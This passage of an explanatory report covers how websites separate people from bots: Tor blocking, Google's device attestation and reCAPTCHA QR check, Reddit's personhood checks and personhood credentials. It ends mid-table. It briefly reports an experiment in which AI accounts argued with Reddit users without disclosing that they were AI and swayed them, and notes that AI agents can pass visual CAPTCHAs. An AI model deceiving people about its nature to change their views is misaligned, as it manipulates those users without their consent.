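Even if Cloudflare counted correctly, 94 per cent of requests is not 94 per cent of users. Prince made this point himself to eWEEK, explaining that a few attackers with automated tools can send a very large number of requests. Suppose that each attacker sends k times as many requests as an ordinary user. Of every 100 requests, 94 come from attackers and 6 from ordinary users, so the attackers' share of all users is:

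(94 / k) / (94 / k + 6)

| Requests sent by an attacker for each one sent by an ordinary user | Attackers as a share of users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |

A scan for security holes can send thousands of requests in a short time, so the lower rows are probably more realistic.

Counting requests rather than users makes little difference to an operator who can only admit or refuse everybody, because an attacker who sends a thousand times as many requests also does roughly a thousand times as much harm. The choice matters much more to an operator who can stop an attacker after the first few bad requests, because each attacker then does little harm and refusing everybody in advance mostly hurts ordinary users. Singh and colleagues found that most attacks from Tor generate a lot of traffic, and thought sites might be able to detect and stop these attacks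 without compromising anyone's privacy.

Blocking an attacker's address would also block everyone else using the same Tor exit, so a site needs a way to tell Tor users apart without learning who they are. Cloudflare staff proposed that Tor Browser solve a puzzle and then send sites an anonymous token, an idea behind Privacy Pass. VPN companies could vouch for their subscribers in a similar way.

Until something like that existed, Cloudflare relied on CAPTCHAs, and Prince said Tor users lost a bit of convenience as a result. He put the company's office IP addresses on the blocklist to show his staff what it was like. Cloudflare then moved to a newer version of reCAPTCHA and stopped asking Tor users to solve another puzzle each time their exit node changed. They still had to solve one on every site they visited, and Prince conceded that Google gave them some of the hardest puzzles because it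 also saw a lot of malicious traffic from Tor.

The Tor Project thought "convenience" understated the burden on users. Some puzzles failed to load or repeated endlessly, and many could be solved only by people who understood English. Users who paid for internet access by the minute might leave the site, or stop using Tor and put themselves at risk. Each of these problems would raise f, the failure rate in the earlier formula.

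Many site owners wanted to be stricter with Tor traffic than Cloudflare was. Prince reported that far more customers had manually blocked Tor addresses than had manually allowed them. In early 2016 the company began letting customers set a rule for Tor as if it were a country. Any customer could admit Tor traffic or require a CAPTCHA, but those on the self-service plans could not block it completely. The Tor Project advised site owners to let Tor users in or move to another provider, according to SecurityWeek's *Internet Firms Clash Over Malicious Traffic and Access*.

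### What Tor users do once admitted

Threat scores and complaints record only abuse, not what an exit's other users were doing. Akamai found that Tor requests were far more likely to be attacks, but that people coming from Tor addresses clicked on ads and bought things at virtually the same rate as everybody else. Both can be true if a small number of attackers send most of the requests. A shop that blocks Tor to stop attacks will therefore also lose some paying customers.

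Wikipedia offers better evidence because it keeps a public history of every edit. It lets Tor users read articles but generally not edit them. Registered editors can ask for an exemption, which administrators grant to people they trust who can explain why they need Tor. This puts the burden of proof on the editor, and it doesn't suit somebody who wants to make one correction without opening an account.

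Wikipedia's block on editing through Tor has never been complete. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2020), in *Are Anonymity-Seekers Just Like Everybody Else?*, found thousands of edits that people had made through Tor despite the block. Other editors were more likely to undo these edits, but they were otherwise similar in quality to edits by other unregistered editors and to the first edits of people with accounts.

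Unregistered editors are the right comparison because Wikipedia has long let them edit and relied on other volunteers to repair the damage. If Tor users do about as well, the quality of their edits is a weak reason to treat them differently. But the Tor users in this comparison had got past a block. Persistent vandals may have tried harder to do so than people with a small correction to make, or less hard, so the mix could change if Wikipedia opened editing to everyone on Tor. Administrators would also find it harder to keep out a vandal who can switch Tor exits. The result applies to people writing text, so a bank can't use it to estimate how many of its login attempts from Tor are break-ins.

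### Browsing with Tor more recently

Researchers know little about how Tor users fare now, partly because Tor Browser doesn't send usage data back to its developers. Gallagher, Patil and colleagues (2018) had 19 non-experts use the browser for a week, who ran into broken sites, slow connections and other problems. In *ReporTor*, Micallef, Cartier and colleagues (2026) built a browser add-on for reporting such problems anonymously. They expected few Tor users to agree to tell researchers which sites they visited, so the five authors tested it themselves. They made Tor Browser their default for all of November 2022 and filed 119 reports about 84 web addresses.

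| Problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Site or page inaccessible | 61% |
| CAPTCHAs | 18% |
| Broken content | 17% |
| Timeouts | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a report could include more than one problem. They are shares of reported problems, not page visits, so the 61 per cent is not comparable with the blocking rates from 2015 and 2017. The authors filed less than one report per person per day, but this undercounts the problems they had, because they usually reported a recurring problem only once and switched to another browser for sites they already knew would fail.

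In 70 per cent of the reports that mentioned CAPTCHAs, the page was also inaccessible. Some CAPTCHAs required users to press and hold a button repeatedly without ever letting them in, and others didn't display. These CAPTCHAs effectively blocked users, even if the site owner meant them as a brief check.

Micallef and colleagues found both of the older kinds of blocking. Airbnb and other sites that used Akamai's bot-management product were inaccessible over Tor, though they note that a site can block Tor this way without its owner realising. Cloudflare did not block Tor by default, but its scoring of addresses still affected Tor users disproportionately. Switching to a different exit only sometimes solved the problem, even in seemingly identical circumstances.

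Some blocks looked like technical faults. Several sites appeared broken in Tor Browser because their servers withheld parts of the page that they sent to Firefox. Pages at the University of Utah timed out through every Tor exit tested, which suggests that the server was ignoring Tor traffic. Users might reasonably blame Tor Browser for these failures, and the site owner would be unlikely to hear about them.

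The study had only five users, all of them researchers, so it can't show how common each problem is for Tor users in general, and only about half of the reports could be reproduced exactly. It is more useful as a record of how sites fail. For example, the password manager LastPass permits logins over Tor but turns this option off by default. A customer who tries to log in over Tor sees an error saying that their country can't be identified, which doesn't mention the setting that would let them in.

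## Device checks: Web Environment Integrity and reCAPTCHA's phone verification

When a website blocks a Tor exit, it rejects visitors because of an address they share with strangers. Device attestation gives a site evidence about the visitor's own machine, so the site could admit someone whose address has a bad reputation. But it can also lead the site to turn away someone on an ordinary home connection if no company will vouch for their phone or computer. Some phone apps already rely on attestation. Google tried to extend it to web pages in 2023 and gave up. In 2026, Google began offering websites a different check, which visitors complete by scanning a QR code with a phone.

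### How a phone proves what it is running

On Android, attestation has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a signing key, supplied by Google, into a protected part of the phone's hardware, where the owner cannot change it.
2. As the phone starts up, the hardware checks each stage of the process and records whether the phone is running the manufacturer's unaltered software. When an app asks, the hardware signs a statement of the result.
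3. Google evaluates the statement and returns a verdict, for example that this is a genuine phone with certified software.
4. The app sends the verdict to its developer's server, and the developer decides whether to admit the user, ask for more proof or refuse.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes this system, the Play Integrity API. Most modern phones and computers contain similar hardware.

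Without attestation, a site has to rely on the browser's own description of what it is running on. Some privacy tools send a plausible but false description, because a site may turn away a visitor who sends none. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, points out that attestation removes this option. Users can refuse to send the signed statement but cannot alter it, and refusing puts them in the unattested group along with the bots.

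The statement also describes a machine, not whoever is using it. *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, an essay on the internet technology blog Educated Guesswork, notes that one approved device can produce attestations for software running on many others. Unless the attester limits how many attestations each device can produce, a site learns only that the sender has access to an approved device.

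### Google's verdicts on Android phones

Play Integrity has three main verdicts. An app receives the middle one by default, and its developer can opt in to the other two.

| Verdict | What a phone on Android 13 or later must have |
|---|---|
| Basic | A hardware key in a physical Android device. The owner may have modified the software, and Google need not have certified it |
| Device | A locked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and a certified manufacturer's version of Android |
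| Strong | Everything required for the device verdict, plus security updates from the last year for every part of the system |

Elliott (2024) announced the update condition in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* as a way for banks, governments and employers to protect sensitive features such as money transfers. It took effect for all apps in May 2025. Google estimated that the condition would reduce strong verdicts on Android 13 and later by about 14.5 per cent, while a change to the device verdict would affect only about 0.4 per cent of responses.

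An app that required the strong verdict would therefore have lost roughly one in seven of the responses that used to qualify. Android 13 came out in 2022, so these phones are not very old. Their owners usually can't fix the problem, because they depend on the manufacturer to release the updates. The estimate is an average across apps and leaves out phones on Android 12 and earlier. It isn't broken down by country, so it doesn't show whether the phones that fail are concentrated in poorer countries, where people might keep cheap phones longer.

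HTTP Toolkit, a maker of software for inspecting web traffic, had warned that attesters could tighten their rules after sites came to depend on attestation, for instance by approving only devices that are still officially supported. Google's update condition is a mild version of this, since it applies only to the optional strong verdict. Google says the condition may change again.

For phones on Android 12 and earlier, Google kept an older definition of the strong verdict that does not require recent updates. A phone on Android 12 can therefore still receive it years after its last patch, while a phone on Android 13 loses it after one year. The device verdict does not require recent updates on any version.

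GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android designed for privacy and security, fails both the device and strong verdicts because it is not a certified manufacturer's version, even when it is fully up to date and running on a phone with a locked bootloader. Its developers object that Google passes phones that have had no security patches for eight years while rejecting a system with better protection. Google's own definitions support the main point of this complaint. The developers also say that some low-quality phones shipped with faulty attestation hardware and that Play Integrity still passes them.

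Google would presumably reply that it can vouch only for software it has tested. Certified phones go through hundreds of compatibility tests, and the company says it can't assure the security or privacy of uncertified ones. That is a reasonable account of what Google knows, but a developer who treats the device verdict as a measure of security will trust some neglected phones and refuse some well-maintained ones.

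GrapheneOS recommends that developers read the hardware's signed statement directly instead of relying on Google's verdict, which would let them accept GrapheneOS as well as the systems Google certifies. Google confirms that any Android developer can do this, but it promotes Play Integrity as the simpler choice. Small developers will probably choose Play Integrity, since few have much to gain from working out which independent systems deserve trust. Direct attestation would not help people who want to modify their own software, because the signed statement would show the modification.

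Google stresses that Play Integrity blocks nobody and that developers decide what to do with the verdict. Elliott recommends a fallback for users who can't get the strong verdict, and Google suggests asking people with less trusted phones for extra verification. Elliott also reports that apps using Play Integrity features average 80 per cent less unauthorised usage than other apps. Because this compares different apps, some of the gap may come from other protections, and Elliott does not say how many legitimate users the apps refused.

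In a 2023 discussion of Google's plans for the web, the programmer Lauren Liberda described taking full control of an Android phone to back up apps, block traffic to certain domains and install updates from outside Google's store. Banking apps then disabled some features, and Liberda could not log in to Snapchat or open the McDonald's app. It's hard to see why a restaurant's loyalty scheme needs the same assurance as a bank, which has a lot to lose from a compromised phone.

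### Web Environment Integrity

Liberda was responding to a proposal to give websites a similar check. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023), written by four Google employees, named Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent for apps as its inspiration. In May 2023, Wiser told the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that a prototype for Android was under way (*Intent to Prototype*).

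Under the proposal, a web page would request an attestation and include a code tied to that request, so nobody could reuse the answer for a different request. An attester, normally the maker of the operating system, would sign a token containing the code and a verdict on the device. The page would pass the token to the site's server, which would check the signature against the attester's public key and decide what to do.

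The token would have identified the attester, such as Google Play, and given the attester's verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. Wiser and colleagues had not decided whether to include the browser's name, a finer grading of devices, or a signal for limiting requests from one device. They thought a finer grading might help sites avoid shutting out older devices. They ruled out a unique device identifier.

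Their case began with advertising, since advertisers will pay only for ads that people see. They also wanted to help sites detect fake engagement on social networks, cheating in web games and malicious apps that imitate banking apps. Sites already tried to do much of this by fingerprinting browsers, and Wiser hoped that an attestation containing very little information could do the same without exposing people to tracking. Apple and Cloudflare had already developed tokens that were more anonymous, but these gave websites no way to tell the attester about its mistakes.

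Several of the most specific objections came from people who worked or had worked on Chromium. Rick Byers, who helps decide which features go into Chromium, asked what would happen to anyone building a new browser. New browsers have traditionally copied established ones, which would no longer be enough if sites also required a signature. Yoav Weiss, who has a similar role, objected to including the browser's name because other Chromium browsers often have to identify themselves as Chrome for sites to work. Alex Russell worried that the feature would entrench the two companies that dominate mobile phones, and asked what it would mean for people using Android without Google's additions.

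Justin Schuh, who had a background in the field, argued that the design tied the user's authenticity too closely to the device's integrity. Such a check could reject an honest person with a modified phone and accept a bot running on an approved one. He accepted that sites needed a better way to detect fake traffic as fingerprinting became harder, but doubted that they needed this design.

Educated Guesswork argued that sites would soon demand more than the basic verdict. Knowing that a player has an approved phone doesn't stop cheating in a game, because the player may be running cheating software on it. To prevent that, the attestation has to cover the browser, its settings and its extensions. The same applies to a site that wants to refuse people with ad blockers. Wiser and colleagues insisted that users could keep their extensions and that even a modified browser could request an attestation.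 But this would make the attestation useless against cheating, and preventing cheating was one of their reasons for wanting it.

EFF conceded that attestation might reduce some fraud. It compared the proposal to handcuffing every shopper to prevent theft, which might lower prices but would burden customers with the shop's problem.

By late July, Byers had written that he would not approve even an experiment with the proposal in its current state, though he still wanted Chromium to do more about inauthentic traffic. He also condemned the threats and doxing that had accompanied criticism elsewhere. In November, Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering Web Environment Integrity. Google planned to pilot a much narrower check for video and audio players embedded in Android apps, and said it had no plans to extend the check to other parts of the web.

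### Testing the holdback

Wiser and colleagues foresaw that sites might refuse everyone without an attestation. To prevent this, they considered a holdback, in which the device would behave as if it didn't support attestation for a small percentage of device-site pairs. A site that refused unattested visitors would then lose some customers with acceptable devices. Google never tried the idea on real traffic, but the invented site from earlier, with 700,000 people and 300,000 bots, shows when it could have worked.

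Suppose that 99 per cent of the people and 5 per cent of the bots have devices that can attest. Without a holdback, the unattested group contains 7,000 people and 285,000 bots, so it is 97.6 per cent bots. The news page, which refuses visitors when the chance that they are bots exceeds 90 per cent, would refuse them all. A 5 per cent holdback raises the number of unattested people to 41,650 and barely changes the number of bots. The bot share falls to 87.3 per cent, so the news page admits everyone.

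More generally, if a is the share of people who can attest and h is the size of the holdback, the share of people who arrive without an attestation is:

1 − a(1 − h)

This share can't fall below h, however popular attestation becomes. The odds that an unattested visitor is a bot can therefore be at most 1/h times what they were before looking at attestation. That limit is 20 times for a 5 per cent holdback and 10 times for a 10 per cent one.

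How large the holdback has to be depends on what the site stands to lose. With the same invented traffic, these are the smallest holdbacks that would make it worthwhile to admit unattested visitors:

| Cost of refusing a person, compared with the harm of admitting a bot | Refuse if the bot share exceeds | Smallest holdback that works |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as great | 90% | 3.6% |
| Three times as great | 75% | 12.8% |
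| Equal | 50% | 41% |
| One ninety-ninth as great | 1% | None |

A small holdback could have kept many news pages open to everyone. It would not have stopped a bank from blocking unattested visitors, or even a ticket seller that considers admitting a bot as bad as losing a customer. EFF similarly predicted, without calculations, that many sites would accept losing a small percentage of visitors.

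The holdback would also have affected challenges. In the earlier example, the news page's operator brought back a puzzle once 95 per cent of people had credentials, even though nine tenths of bots could pass it. With a 5 per cent holdback, that puzzle would no longer be worth using, because too many ordinary customers would have to solve it. A puzzle that stopped four fifths of bots would still be worth using, so people without attestation could expect more challenges than other visitors even if sites never refused them.

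Wiser worried that bad actors would hide in the holdback by sending no attestation, and anti-fraud companies had said the holdback would make the feature less valuable to them. Byers answered that the same was true of any browser that didn't support attestation. Both were right. The holdback protects people without attestation by making a missing attestation weaker evidence against them, but the anti-fraud companies wanted that evidence to be strong.

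The arithmetic assumes that a site can't tell held-back visitors from those who can never attest, which would have been hard to guarantee. EFF expected some sites to tell rejected visitors to reset their browser data until they got an attestation. With a 10 per cent holdback and a fresh draw each time, only 1 per cent of people with supported devices would still be without one after a single reset, and 0.1 per cent after two. Someone with an unsupported phone would never get one. To limit tracking, Wiser and colleagues wanted users to be able to reset the data behind their tokens, and private windows to keep separate data. Storing the holdback with that data would mean a new draw after each reset, but storing it more permanently would mean keeping a record of the device after its owner had tried to erase it.

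A site might also have used other clues, assuming that an unattested visitor who appeared to be using Chrome on a new Android phone lacked attestation because of a holdback, and refusing one who appeared to be using Linux. Bots could imitate the Chrome visitor, so the site would gain little, but honest Linux users would still lose access. Dominic Farolino raised a related problem on the Chromium list. If Google used holdbacks in Chrome but not in WebView, the component that displays web pages inside Android apps, sites would try to detect WebView and treat a missing attestation there as conclusive.

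Somebody would also have had to choose the holdback percentage and defend it. Byers suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it if the feature proved useful and did no visible harm. EFF thought Google had a conflict of interest, because a smaller holdback would let its advertising business verify more clicks. HTTP Toolkit doubted that holdbacks would survive commercial pressure. These are predictions, but the company running the holdback would have a real incentive to shrink it, because its customers would be asking for that.

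### The QR code in reCAPTCHA

Google's next device check was a commercial product, which needed no agreement from other browser makers. Zhen (2026) announced it on 22 April in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, as part of a set of tools for dealing with bots and AI agents. When the system detects potentially fraudulent behaviour by an agent, a site can ask for a human to scan a QR code. Google calls this reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification on its support page.

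The browser displays the code, and the visitor scans it with a phone. According to Google's documentation, the phone then runs the verification in its trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. On Android, the visitor presses one button to confirm and another to finish. On an iPhone, a small temporary app opens, and the visitor presses "Done". Someone already browsing on a phone gets a button instead of a code.

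Google says it introduced the new check because sophisticated bots and click farms, which pay people to solve challenges, can sometimes get past the image and audio ones. Moving the test to a separate phone makes large-scale attacks on sites harder. Zhen says the aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable", and expects most visitors never to see a challenge. Google has not published how often bots or people pass the QR code check, so q and f in the earlier formula are unknown.

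Zhen also announced that all existing reCAPTCHA customers were now Fraud Defense customers, but said that existing installations would stay as they were. This would avoid a sudden change across the more than 14 million domains that Google says its tools protect. Google's *Fraud Defense release notes* first list the QR code on 24 July, as a preview, along with an engine that lets a site write its own rules for triggering challenges. The rules can use a visitor's risk score, browser header, IP address or network, so a site could challenge every VPN user on the first request, which would be a default-suspect policy. Google's documentation doesn't specify when the system will choose a QR code over an image puzzle.

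### Who cannot complete the scan

An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, a package of Google software that most Android phones include. For iPhones, Google's support page lists iOS 15 as the minimum, with a separate reCAPTCHA app required on versions up to 16.4. The developer documentation lists iOS 16 as the minimum, so results may be inconsistent on iOS 15.

| Visitor | Can they complete the scan? |
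|---|---|
| Computer user with a supported phone | Yes |
| Android user with an older version of Play Services | After updating it, if the phone can |
| GrapheneOS user who has installed Play Services | Yes for now, according to GrapheneOS |
| User of an Android version without Play Services | No |
| iPhone user on a version before iOS 15 | No |
| Person without a smartphone | No |

The first row matters for people with unusual computers because Web Environment Integrity would have checked the device showing the page, while reCAPTCHA's QR code lets someone with a self-built browser on Linux pass with an ordinary phone. The QR code suits a Tor user less well, because they would have to involve a second device that normally connects without Tor.

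GrapheneOS lets users install Play Services in a sandbox, without the special privileges it has on other phones. If the scan works with sandboxed Play Services, Google apparently doesn't require the device verdict, which GrapheneOS can't obtain. People who chose GrapheneOS to avoid Google's software would still have to install some of it or use another phone. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* describes similar difficulties for /e/OS and LineageOS. /e/OS includes microG, which imitates Play Services but still communicates with Google's servers. LineageOS leaves microG out because of security concerns about how it works.

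The 14.5 per cent estimate for Play Integrity covers phones with outdated security patches, while the QR check requires a recent version of Play Services, which Google updates separately. A phone can fail the strong verdict and still complete the scan, so the estimate doesn't show how many people would fail the QR check. Google's requirements also don't show how many people lack a compatible phone, or where they live.

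In May 2026, several outlets reported that the new system would shut out people without Google's software. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) warned that de-Googled phones would fail the test by default. PiunikaWeb, which traced the requirement back to October 2025, said people using them might be locked out of websites. CyberInsider reported that critics accused Google of effectively locking out anyone without approved devices and software.

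These phones fail the scan, but their users can still get access to the site. In March, Google's support page listed the compatible devices without mentioning an alternative, so the reports were a fair reading of it. By July, Google had added a notice that the check was experimental and that people who couldn't complete it should use the visual or audio challenge. That alternative adds a step and may involve a harder puzzle.

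EFF still considers the check as bad as Web Environment Integrity. It argues that Google is making it easier for services to block independent versions of Android, and that attestation in general would let sites refuse people who use ad blockers or extensions that help people with visual impairments read pages. The requirements support the first concern because they favour phones with Google's own software. The second concern doesn't apply to the QR code on a computer, since the phone checks itself and has no apparent way to inspect the computer's browser.

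The fallback protects people without a suitable phone, but it also lets bots skip the phone check if they can solve the visual challenge, as many AI agents now can. The QR code can therefore make fraud more expensive only if Google makes the alternatives harder or removes them, and either change would hurt the people who depend on them.

Google had not announced either change in its release notes by the end of August, and the QR code was still in preview. Google has also been testing a challenge in which visitors make hand gestures in front of a webcam. Android Authority (2026) reports that people who can't complete the gesture challenge get the visual and audio challenges too.

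## Proving personhood: Reddit's checks and people without identity documents

A phone scan shows that a visitor can use an approved phone, but not how many accounts that person has. This matters more on a discussion site than on a news page, because somebody with a thousand accounts can make one opinion look popular. A discussion site may want evidence that a person is behind each account, or that nobody holds more than a few. In 2026, Reddit, whose members mostly post under pseudonyms, began asking some accounts for evidence that a person is behind them.

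### Reddit's rule for suspicious accounts

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had promised some form of human check after an experiment in which AI accounts argued with Reddit users without disclosing that they were AI. Social Media Today reports that the accounts changed people's minds more often than human commenters did. On 25 March 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would continue to admit accounts without proof of personhood, and would ask an account to confirm that a person was behind it only if its behaviour suggested automation.

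Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman expected these requests to be rare. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, which quotes TechCrunch, adds that Reddit looks at account-level signals and how quickly an account writes or posts. Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI, so the check concerns only who runs the account. Reddit may restrict an account that fails, but Huffman did not say what the account would lose or for how long.

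Reddit labels bots that follow its rules. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels, one for apps built on Reddit's developer platform and one for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or their developers have registered. The labels moved to account profiles on 31 March. Reddit wants users to assume that an account without a label belongs to a person, which is the opposite of a scheme in which people carry the credential.

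PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) notes that Reddit could label a volunteer moderator's account as an app even if the moderator writes every comment by hand and uses a short script only for repetitive chores. Huffman acknowledged the problem and said the system would try to separate fully automated accounts from those a person still controls. Reddit also encourages developers to keep separate accounts for their programs and for themselves.

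This is a default-allow policy for posting, which can reduce the number of people wrongly refused. Suppose a hypothetical site has 950,000 human accounts and 50,000 bots, and its detector flags 80 per cent of the bots and 0.5 per cent of the people. The site would challenge 40,000 bots and 4,750 people. If one person in ten can't complete the check, it would wrongly restrict 475 people, compared with 95,000 if it required the check of everybody.

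The selective policy also leaves 10,000 bots unchallenged, and a weak check would let many of the flagged bots through. If nine tenths of them pass, the site restricts 4,000 bots along with the 475 people. Those people are unlikely to be a random sample, because someone who pastes in prepared answers or controls a computer by voice may look automated every day and so be challenged repeatedly.

Reddit plans to make it easier to report suspected bots, and Huffman wants its systems to consider comments that accuse somebody of being a bot. PPC Land reports fears that hostile groups could use these reports and accusations to force checks on people with unpopular views. The announcement described no specific safeguard against this.

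### Results since March

Reddit's published figures on fighting bots mostly concern measures other than its personhood checks. It removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day. PPC Land first presented these removals as part of the new policy, then issued a correction because they had begun long before it. In June, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), Huffman said that Reddit was blocking up to 23 million spam views a day and cancelling nearly two million inauthentic votes.

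Reddit did not disclose how many accounts had to verify, how many failed or how many successfully appealed, either in that update or in its executives' prepared remarks on the July earnings call (Reddit, 2026). Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the requests are as rare as Huffman promised. Reddit had more than 130 million daily users by then, so if its detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, more than 13,000 people would have to verify.

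The appeal process matters as much as the error rate. PPC Land describes a Reddit user who had earlier lost an Instagram account after Instagram mistook her for a bot. She sent in video recordings of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no way to reach a human reviewer. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a person can supply fairly strong evidence of being human and still not recover an account.

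X, formerly Twitter, has adopted a similar trigger but a different test. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reports that from October, X may ask accounts with unusual or automated-looking activity to complete a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

In its third-quarter results, Reddit announced a move to a mostly logged-in site, starting with tests in some markets outside the United States. Engadget's *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search* reports that Huffman expected more engagement and better advertising data, and wanted to protect Reddit's content from scraping. According to Business Today's *Reddit plans to restrict access for logged out users* (2026), he said that most unauthorised access came through logged-out browsing.

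Reddit hasn't decided how much visitors from search engines or shared links will see before they have to log in. It is also developing a private mode, but for people who already have accounts. A reader could therefore have to register without having done anything suspicious, while an account holder could still post without proving personhood. This reverses the usual practice of letting anyone read but checking people who want to post, because Reddit is protecting its text from scrapers as well as its discussions from spam.

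### What each method proves

For now, Reddit relies on passkeys and on the fingerprint or face recognition built into phones and computers. When someone sets up a passkey, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys and gives the site the public one. To run a check, the site sends a random number. The person unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The site can verify the signature without receiving any fingerprint or face data.

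In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Huffman calls face or fingerprint recognition the most lightweight option because somebody has to be there to touch or look at the device. This helps against a program running unattended but does little against one person with fifty accounts, who can create fifty passkeys and touch the sensor each time. A program can also imitate the device in software unless the site requires a signed statement from the manufacturer, which would bring in the device requirements described earlier.

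| Method | What passing suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, face or fingerprint unlock | Somebody was present at a device | Whether the same person did this for other accounts |
| Liveness check | A live face was in front of a camera | Whether the face was real, and whether it has passed before |
| World ID | The credential came from a person who had not enrolled before | Whether that person still controls it |
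| Government ID | The sender had a valid document, perhaps with a matching face | Whether the document and picture were genuine or borrowed |

World ID is a credential that people can get by having their irises scanned. Huffman has said the internet needs systems like this, which could distinguish one person from another without a name or a government document. Reddit was still considering World ID when he announced the policy.

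Huffman called government ID services the least secure, least private and least preferred choice. Reddit uses them only where the law requires it, and he named the United Kingdom and Australia. People there may have to prove their identity or age even if nothing about their account looks automated.

Reddit also wants outside companies to run the stronger checks. Reddit wouldn't learn a user's real identity, and the checking company wouldn't learn their Reddit username or activity. This would protect people better than sending a passport scan to Reddit, but users would still have to trust the two companies not to combine their records. Some users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory, whatever the safeguards.

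### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to remove most of that need for trust. Its 32 authors came from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and from universities and digital-identity groups. The paper argued that AI systems would soon pass most online tests of humanity but still couldn't appear convincingly in person or break modern cryptography. An issuer could therefore check a person once, using some offline evidence, and give them a credential that software can't forge.

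The issuer must give each person at most one credential. A website must be able to recognise a credential it has seen before, but the site and the issuer must not be able to find out who holds it or where else that person uses it, even if they pool their records.

These conditions seem to conflict, since recognising somebody normally requires an identifier. One way to reconcile them is to make a different identifier for each site. Suppose that the holder's device keeps a secret number k, which the issuer has certified without learning it. When the person visits a site named s, the device calculates a pseudonym:

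P = F(k, s)

F always gives the same result for the same inputs, but its results reveal nothing about k. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret, without revealing which one. The same person gets the same P on every visit to Reddit, so Reddit can limit them to one verified account. Another site has a different s, so it receives an unrelated pseudonym.

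A passkey can also give each site an unrelated key, but a person can generate as many passkeys as they like, while the issuer limits how many secrets it certifies for each person. Adler and colleagues argue that phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys also aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people.

They propose a compromise: several issuers, each issuing no more than one credential per person. A single worldwide issuer would enforce that limit best, but it would have great power over who could take part online and would be a tempting place to misuse personal data. Unlimited credentials would avoid that concentration of power but would do little about fake accounts.

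If a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open five accounts by enrolling with all five. A campaign that wants 10,000 verified accounts would need credentials from at least 2,000 people, whether given or stolen. That is much harder than finding one person willing to touch a sensor 10,000 times, though it isn't impossible for a rich attacker.

People can rent out credentials, too. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots, if sites don't limit the number of accounts per credential. They want credentials to expire or require regular renewal, so a buyer can't use one forever. At each renewal, a holder could fail because they had lost a document or changed phones.

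A credential that sites can recognise also makes a ban harder to evade. Adler and colleagues count this as a benefit, since a suspended spammer couldn't simply open a new account. Somebody suspended by mistake couldn't open one either, which raises C, the harm of refusing a person in the earlier formula. A site that uses these credentials therefore needs a better appeal process than one that bans email addresses.

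### Three ways to establish that someone is a person

The issuer needs some evidence that an applicant is a person. Adler and colleagues discuss government documents, biometrics and social graphs (records of who knows whom), each of which leaves out different people.

A government could offer a credential to everybody with a tax number. Most of these numbers already belong to one person each, and applicants wouldn't need to appear in person again if they had to do so for the original document. But an issuer that relies on official documents will reproduce the gaps in the official system. The government might also try to find out what credential holders do online. Adler and colleagues warn that it could compel sites to hand over their records, so the cryptography has to protect holders' privacy even if sites do so.

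Biometric checks can include people without identity documents. But to detect somebody trying to enrol twice, an issuer has to compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, so it must keep some form of the biometric data or rely on others who do. People whose eyes, fingers or faces the equipment can't read would need another way to prove personhood.

In a system based on social graphs, existing members vouch for new ones. This could suit a refugee who has lost every document but has relatives or colleagues in the system. It would be less useful to someone who arrives alone. A group could also vouch for people who don't exist, so the issuer would have to look for clusters of accounts with few connections to anyone else.

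Adler and colleagues name equitable access as one of four matters that every system must manage carefully, along with free expression, checks on power and resistance to attack. Their main structural answer is to offer a choice of issuers, which helps only if a site accepts an issuer the person can use. Someone with a passport, a tax number and a recent phone might qualify for all five credentials in the example and have four spare accounts, while someone without documents might struggle to get even one credential.

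They also want policymakers to work out where people could use a personhood credential instead of showing identification. This would be an improvement for people who don't want to reveal their documents, but it wouldn't help people who have no documents unless the credential could be issued without them.

Sites could use personhood credentials without refusing anybody. Adler and colleagues suggest promoting or labelling verified accounts, or letting users filter out unverified ones. An unverified person could then still post, but might have hardly any readers. As more people verified to avoid this, staying unverified would look more suspicious, much as in the unraveling described earlier. Even a voluntary credential therefore needs a fallback, preferably one that lets people reach an audience as well as post.

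### World ID and its regulators

World ID is the best-known attempt to give every person in the world a single credential. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, launched it publicly in July 2023 under the name Worldcoin, after field trials of its iris scanner. A person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises and turns the iris pattern into a code. The system compares the code with those of earlier applicants and, if it finds no match, lets the person's phone hold a World ID. The phone can later prove to a website that its owner has a World ID without revealing the code.

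In spring 2025, the company said about 12 million people had verified themselves at an Orb, or about 0.15 per cent of the world's population. If Reddit had required an Orb scan then, at least nine in ten of its 130 million daily users would have lacked one, even if all 12 million verified people used the site daily. Getting a scan also meant travelling to an Orb, and many countries had none.

Authorities in several places have restricted the project:

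| Place | Action | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
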